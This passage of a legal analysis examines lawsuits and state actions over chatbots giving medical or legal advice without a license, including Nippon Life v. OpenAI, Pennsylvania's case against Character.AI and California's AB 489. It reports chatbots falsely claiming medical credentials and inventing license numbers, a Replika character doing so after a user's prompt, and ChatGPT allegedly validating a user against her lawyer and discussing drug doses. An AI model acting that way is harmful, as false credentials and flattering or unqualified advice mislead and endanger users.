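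Two rulings elsewhere also went against OpenAI without deciding whether it was liable for a chatbot's advice. In one, in April 2026, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and gave OpenAI until April 17 to give his chat logs to lawyers for the woman suing the company. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that she had sued the week before. The decision shows that a local judge can order OpenAI to hand over chat logs quickly when someone may be in danger. Rosenthal has no similar emergency, and he can ask for his own logs in ordinary discovery.

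In the other ruling that month, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a lawsuit over a murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT. OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to one in state court, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A federal court could therefore rule on OpenAI's liability for a user's mental deterioration before the state judge does.

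### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* and legal software

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026, making a similar argument about practicing law without a license. The dispute began after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits case with Nippon in January 2024, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

Dela Torre later wanted to reopen her case. When her lawyer reminded her that she had signed away any further claims, she uploaded his message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon, ChatGPT agreed that he was. She fired him and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. After the court refused to reopen it, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit.

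Nippon argues that OpenAI practiced law without a license by producing legal arguments and documents for her particular dispute, and that this helped her abuse the courts at Nippon's expense. The alleged conversation resembles Rosenthal's in that a licensed professional had given unwelcome advice and ChatGPT supported the person who wanted to reject it.

But Dela Torre received the advice, and Nippon was her opponent. States license lawyers mainly to protect clients and the courts, so a judge could reject Nippon's claim because the law was not meant to protect an opposing insurer. That ruling would not hurt Rosenthal's case, because he was in the position of the patient. Nippon could also lose because Dela Torre chose to file the papers herself, and that reasoning would be more worrying for Rosenthal.

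In its first public response, before it had to answer in court, OpenAI told Law360 that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever." OpenAI would normally move to dismiss next, but the court does not appear to have ruled on the licensing theory yet.

Courts have ruled on older kinds of legal software, and one decision involved California law. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a man paid to use a website that prepared bankruptcy papers from the information he entered. The website chose which legal exemptions he should claim and supplied citations. The Ninth Circuit held that the company behind the site had practiced law without a license by giving "personalized — albeit automated — counsel."

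*Reynoso* is probably the best precedent for the idea that a company can practice a profession through software. The court held the company responsible without requiring that an employee read the customer's answers. But the site had advertised its legal expertise, and the court limited its decision to those facts. California courts have also long counted legal advice as the practice of law, whereas Section 2052 requires an act such as treating or prescribing.

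OpenAI would prefer *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal case in Missouri. Customers accused LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, of practicing law without a license. The judge refused to end the case in the company's favor, but she relied on the work LegalZoom's human employees did in preparing the documents, not on the software. The company then settled. A Missouri statute also let the customers sue for three times what they had paid for unlicensed legal work, an advantage Rosenthal lacks.

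### What binds a San Francisco judge

A California trial judge must follow published decisions from the California Supreme Court and from any of the state's appeals courts. If two appeals courts disagree, the judge can choose between them. None of these courts appears to have decided whether a chatbot maker can violate a professional licensing law, so the judge in Rosenthal's case will have to reason from older cases about human healers.

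Conway's ruling in *Garcia* does not bind a California judge, because it came from a federal trial court applying Florida law, but Rosenthal's lawyers can still cite it. Conway's approach to product liability may be persuasive, since it offers a practical way to separate a chatbot's design from its ideas. Her doubts about the free speech defense may carry less weight now. She ruled ten months before the US Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, which a California judge must follow on the First Amendment.

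*Reynoso* is more relevant to the licensing claim but is not binding either. State courts have final authority over California law, even when a federal appeals court has interpreted it. Any decision in *Nippon Life* would have less influence, because it would probably depend on Illinois law and on an injury to someone other than the user.

A ruling on a demurrer in JCCP 5431 would not be binding precedent, because one trial judge cannot bind another. But if Rosenthal's lawsuit joins the proceeding, the judge who made the ruling would hear his case and would be unlikely to answer the same legal question differently. His lawyers could still argue that his facts are different. If his case stays separate, another judge could treat the ruling as guidance or disagree with it.

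An appeals court could give a binding answer on whether Section 2052 applies to a chatbot, and Rosenthal could win or lose his licensing claim because of a ruling in someone else's case. A company that loses a demurrer can't appeal immediately, but it can ask the First Appellate District to step in early by issuing a writ, an order to the trial judge. The court turns down most such requests, but it is more likely to accept one that raises a new legal question affecting many cases, as this one would. If the court published its opinion, every trial judge in California would have to follow it unless another appeals court disagreed.

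## How have states used licensing law against chatbots?

Pennsylvania appears to be the only state that has sued a chatbot maker for practicing medicine without a license. Its case, filed in May 2026, concerns a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Other states have mostly relied on consumer protection law or written new statutes. Utah has let a few AI systems do some of a doctor's work under supervision.

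| State | Approach | Does it cover medical advice from a chatbot that claims no license? |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Suit under the medical licensing law | Probably not, on the facts alleged |
| California | AB 489, a 2025 law on AI that poses as a clinician | No, though Section 2052 might |
| Delaware | A 2026 law on "nonhuman" practitioners | Yes, if the advice counts as practicing medicine |
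| Florida and eight other states | Suits that focus on OpenAI's safety claims | Only indirectly |
| Utah | Agreements with particular companies | It permits some systems to act, on conditions |

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI's maker

Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees the state's licensing boards, has a 12-member task force that looks into chatbots posing as professionals. The Shapiro Administration described the Character.AI case as the first enforcement action from that work. The department filed the case on May 1, 2026, on behalf of the State Board of Medicine.

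The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a test by a state investigator. He opened a free Character.AI account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. Its profile read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have attended medical school in London, practiced for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave him an invalid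 license number.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or present themselves as authorized to practice it. In its complaint, the state accuses the company of unlawful practice in general terms, but the specific violations it identifies are Emilie's use of the title of psychiatrist and a false license number. It does not allege that Emilie recommended a drug or harmed anyone. The act doesn't require the state to prove an injury, and a court that finds unlawful practice must order the defendant to stop.

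The state is asking for that order and for a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case is pending. It is not asking for damages, according to the law firm Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026).

Emilie claimed a license and gave very little advice, so this case, like *Garcia*, concerns a different wrong from the one Rosenthal alleges. To prove its case, Pennsylvania can check a license number against its own records, while Rosenthal needs a judge to decide whether replies about his drugs amounted to treatment. Free speech is also less of an obstacle for Pennsylvania, because a state can punish a false claim to a medical license much more easily than it can punish advice.

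A win for Pennsylvania would therefore leave Rosenthal's main question unanswered. It could still help him answer the objection that software is not a person, because the court would have held a company responsible for words that no employee wrote. A California judge would not have to follow the decision.

### The company's defense

Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, has said its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-playing, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. This defense is stronger than OpenAI's warnings about mistakes, because people use Character.AI to act out stories. The investigator had created a character of his own for the conversation, so the company could argue that Emilie was playing along with him.

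But he also asked a factual question about a license in his own state and got a false answer. The law firm Cooley thinks that claiming credentials may be enough to violate the Pennsylvania statute, even without any clinical care. It also warns that disclaimers can be used to show that a company knew the law.

Another possible defense is that users create many of the characters. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), calls the company's responsibility for such characters a significant open question. The complaint doesn't identify who created Emilie. If a user wrote the profile, Section 230 might protect the company from liability for the words "Doctor of psychiatry." The law would be much less likely to cover the license number, which the company's system produced during the chat.

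Reporters at the news organization Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's test on other services. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five role-playing and companion sites gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. A Replika character first declined to give advice and recommended a health care provider, but it gave a number after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. Suits like Pennsylvania's are therefore unlikely to affect ChatGPT much unless states also challenge the medical advice it gives.

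### The bankruptcy

The Pennsylvania court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, including private suits for damages, with an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers.

The Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual* describes a test under which the exception covers actions to prevent future violations of the law. But courts generally pause a suit that serves the government's financial interest, according to Gatti (2024). Pennsylvania wants the company to stop certain conduct and is not seeking money, so its case should be able to continue.

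The sale of the company's assets could cause more trouble for the state, because an order against Character Technologies would accomplish little once someone else was running the chatbots. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around December 31.

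Pennsylvania could then try to add the buyer to the case or sue it separately. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims. Such terms usually protect a buyer from the seller's liabilities, but they don't let the buyer itself break state licensing law. If Pennsylvania drops the case after the sale, the first court test of medical licensing law against a chatbot maker may end without a decision.

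State officials have also tried to use Character.AI's bankruptcy to change the product. On October 14, 40 attorneys general filed a notice listing concerns that any sale should address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report from a small website, says their conditions include removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy. According to Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026), they later objected to the sale and asked the judge to exclude sensitive user data and the models trained on it. The company's announcement says the buyer will uphold its safety standards but doesn't mention the doctor characters.

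### California's AB 489

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets the state enforce its existing bans on misleading medical titles against companies that develop or deploy AI systems using those titles. The bans cover both a system's advertising and what the system does. The law also forbids words that imply a licensed human is providing the AI's advice or care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

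AB 489 restricts claims about licenses, not advice, so a chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee, a psychiatrist" would probably violate it, but one that states it is an AI and then tells a user to halve a dose probably would not. To show a violation, Rosenthal would need messages in which ChatGPT implied that it, or someone behind it, had a license.

Licensing boards enforce AB 489. For medicine, that generally means the Medical Board of California, which can seek an injunction. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as possible responses. Discipline is a much less serious threat to OpenAI than to a psychologist, because OpenAI has no license to lose. The advisory also treats "clinical terminology" as a possible violation if it could lead consumers to think the AI is a licensed professional. That seems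 broader than the statute, since a chatbot can use the word "hypomania" without implying that it is licensed.

AB 489 does not expressly let patients sue, so a separate claim for violating it would probably fail for the same reason as one under Section 2052. A patient could still cite a violation in a UCL or negligence claim. By contrast, the CHATBOT Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would let affected people sue over chatbots that imply they hold a professional license, according to Alston & Bird.

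Another problem for Rosenthal is that AB 489, which the governor signed on October 11, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, after the events that led to his hospitalization. His lawyers could argue that it only clarified existing law. In *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a law that merely clarifies an earlier one to apply to past events.

Rosenthal would have some official support for arguing that existing law already prohibited the conduct described in AB 489. The Medical Board of California's staff took that view, at least for medicine, in the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes the bill as making it "crystal clear" that existing laws apply to AI. But OpenAI could point to the bill's official digest, which states that the bill expands the scope of existing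 crimes. Courts are especially reluctant to apply an expanded criminal law to past conduct. Even if Rosenthal won this argument, he would still lack evidence that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have a license.

OpenAI might also use AB 489 in its defense. Lawmakers considered health advice from AI and banned only misleading claims about who provides it, so the company could argue that they did not regard the advice itself as illegal. That inference is weak because the Senate committee listed Section 2052 among the existing laws, and nothing in AB 489 narrows it. Still, California's legislators could have been more explicit. Delaware's 2026 law, as Cooley describes it, bars AI systems both from using medical titles and from practicing medicine.

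### Enforcement of Section 2052 in California

Neither the Medical Board of California nor the state's attorney general appears to have taken public action against a general-purpose chatbot under Section 2052. The board keeps complaints and investigations confidential in their early stages, so it could be investigating a chatbot without the public knowing.

The board can refer cases to prosecutors. With the approval of the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, it can also ask a court to stop an unlicensed person from practicing. Its staff thought AB 489 might lead to more complaints and planned a new code for tracking them.

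In January 2025, the California attorney general's office said in an advisory that only human professionals can hold a license to practice medicine in the state, according to Alston & Bird. The advisory isn't binding on judges, and as far as Alston & Bird's account shows, it didn't explain when a chatbot's advice becomes medical practice. But Rosenthal could cite it as evidence that OpenAI had notice of the state's position five months before his first conversation with ChatGPT.

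OpenAI can argue that the lack of enforcement shows that officials don't consider ChatGPT's answers to be medical practice. Courts usually give such inaction little weight, because agencies have limited budgets and many reasons not to bring a case. But it could still make a judge more cautious about reading Section 2052 broadly in a private lawsuit.

### Florida and the October 2026 suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, a claim for conduct that harms the community as a whole. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, the state accuses OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even as the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice.

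The complaint says several of OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT to manage their health care, without disclosing that it could be wrong. Any posted before Rosenthal was hospitalized could help him show that OpenAI encouraged the kind of trust he placed in ChatGPT. Florida's own theory depends only on whether OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT or harmed the public, not on whether ChatGPT practiced medicine.

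Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers and large passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix say the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, with dangerous medical advice as one of many examples, alongside violence, suicide and delusions. Such a charge is typical of consumer protection cases. Some suits add other claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law.

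Consumer protection law is convenient for an attorney general because the state can compare OpenAI's advertising with what its products did, without having to prove that software practiced a profession. One lawsuit can also cover many different harms, most of which a licensing case would leave out.

A deceptive advertising claim could protect patients less than a licensing claim, though, because OpenAI could respond partly by changing its advertising while ChatGPT went on suggesting doses. An order under a licensing law would have to address the suggestions. The states' suits may help Rosenthal most by uncovering evidence, especially OpenAI's internal records about health advice.

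### Utah's supervised approach

Utah law lets companies sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, under which they follow agreed terms in exchange for some flexibility in how the state applies its rules. Cooley gives the example of ElizaChat, a mental health chat app that has signed one.

The state also lets certain AI systems renew or issue some prescriptions under supervision.

A company in Utah can therefore ask for permission, accept limits and show the state how its system performs. OpenAI has no obvious way to do the same in California, where it can't get a medical license.

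OpenAI could cite Utah's approach as evidence that AI can safely do some of a doctor's work. Rosenthal could answer that even an AI-friendly state requires approval and supervision, and that ChatGPT had neither when it allegedly discussed his mood stabilizer. His answer seems stronger, also because good results with simpler prescriptions would be a poor guide to psychiatric drugs, where a mistake can put someone in the hospital and patients' reports of how they feel may be unreliable.

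### Licensing boards or private lawsuits?

A licensing board can act before anyone gets hurt. Pennsylvania acted after one investigator had one conversation with a chatbot, while Rosenthal has to show that ChatGPT's advice helped put him in the hospital. Boards also know more about medicine than most judges and jurors do, and they can set one rule for everyone. If juries decide these cases one by one, OpenAI could be held liable in one trial for answering a question and in another for refusing to answer a similar one.

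Boards have weaknesses too. They mainly discipline license holders, and few have the money or technical staff for a long legal fight with a company that Florida's complaint values at more than $850 billion. Doctors usually hold many of the seats, including 8 of 15 on California's board, and have an interest in keeping competitors out. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law.

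The best argument for private suits is that boards do not compensate patients. If California's board won an injunction against OpenAI, it would not cover Rosenthal's hospital bills. Private lawyers can also sue when officials do not, and they can obtain internal records that would otherwise stay secret. But private cases often settle before anyone decides the legal question, as *Garcia* did, and a defendant's bankruptcy can halt them while a state's case continues.

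OpenAI could ask the judge to let the Medical Board consider the question first. In *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a UCL suit over insurance rates should wait until the state's insurance commissioner had considered the issue. The comparison is not very close. The commissioner had a detailed process for reviewing rates, but the Medical Board has no similar process for deciding a patient's claim against an unlicensed company, so waiting for the board could delay the suit indefinitely.

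It would be reasonable for licensing boards and legislators to set broad rules about what chatbots may tell patients, and for injured users to sue for damages. A judge who took this approach would be cautious about a UCL injunction that changed ChatGPT's medical answers for everyone, but would have much less reason to dismiss Rosenthal's claim for his own injuries.
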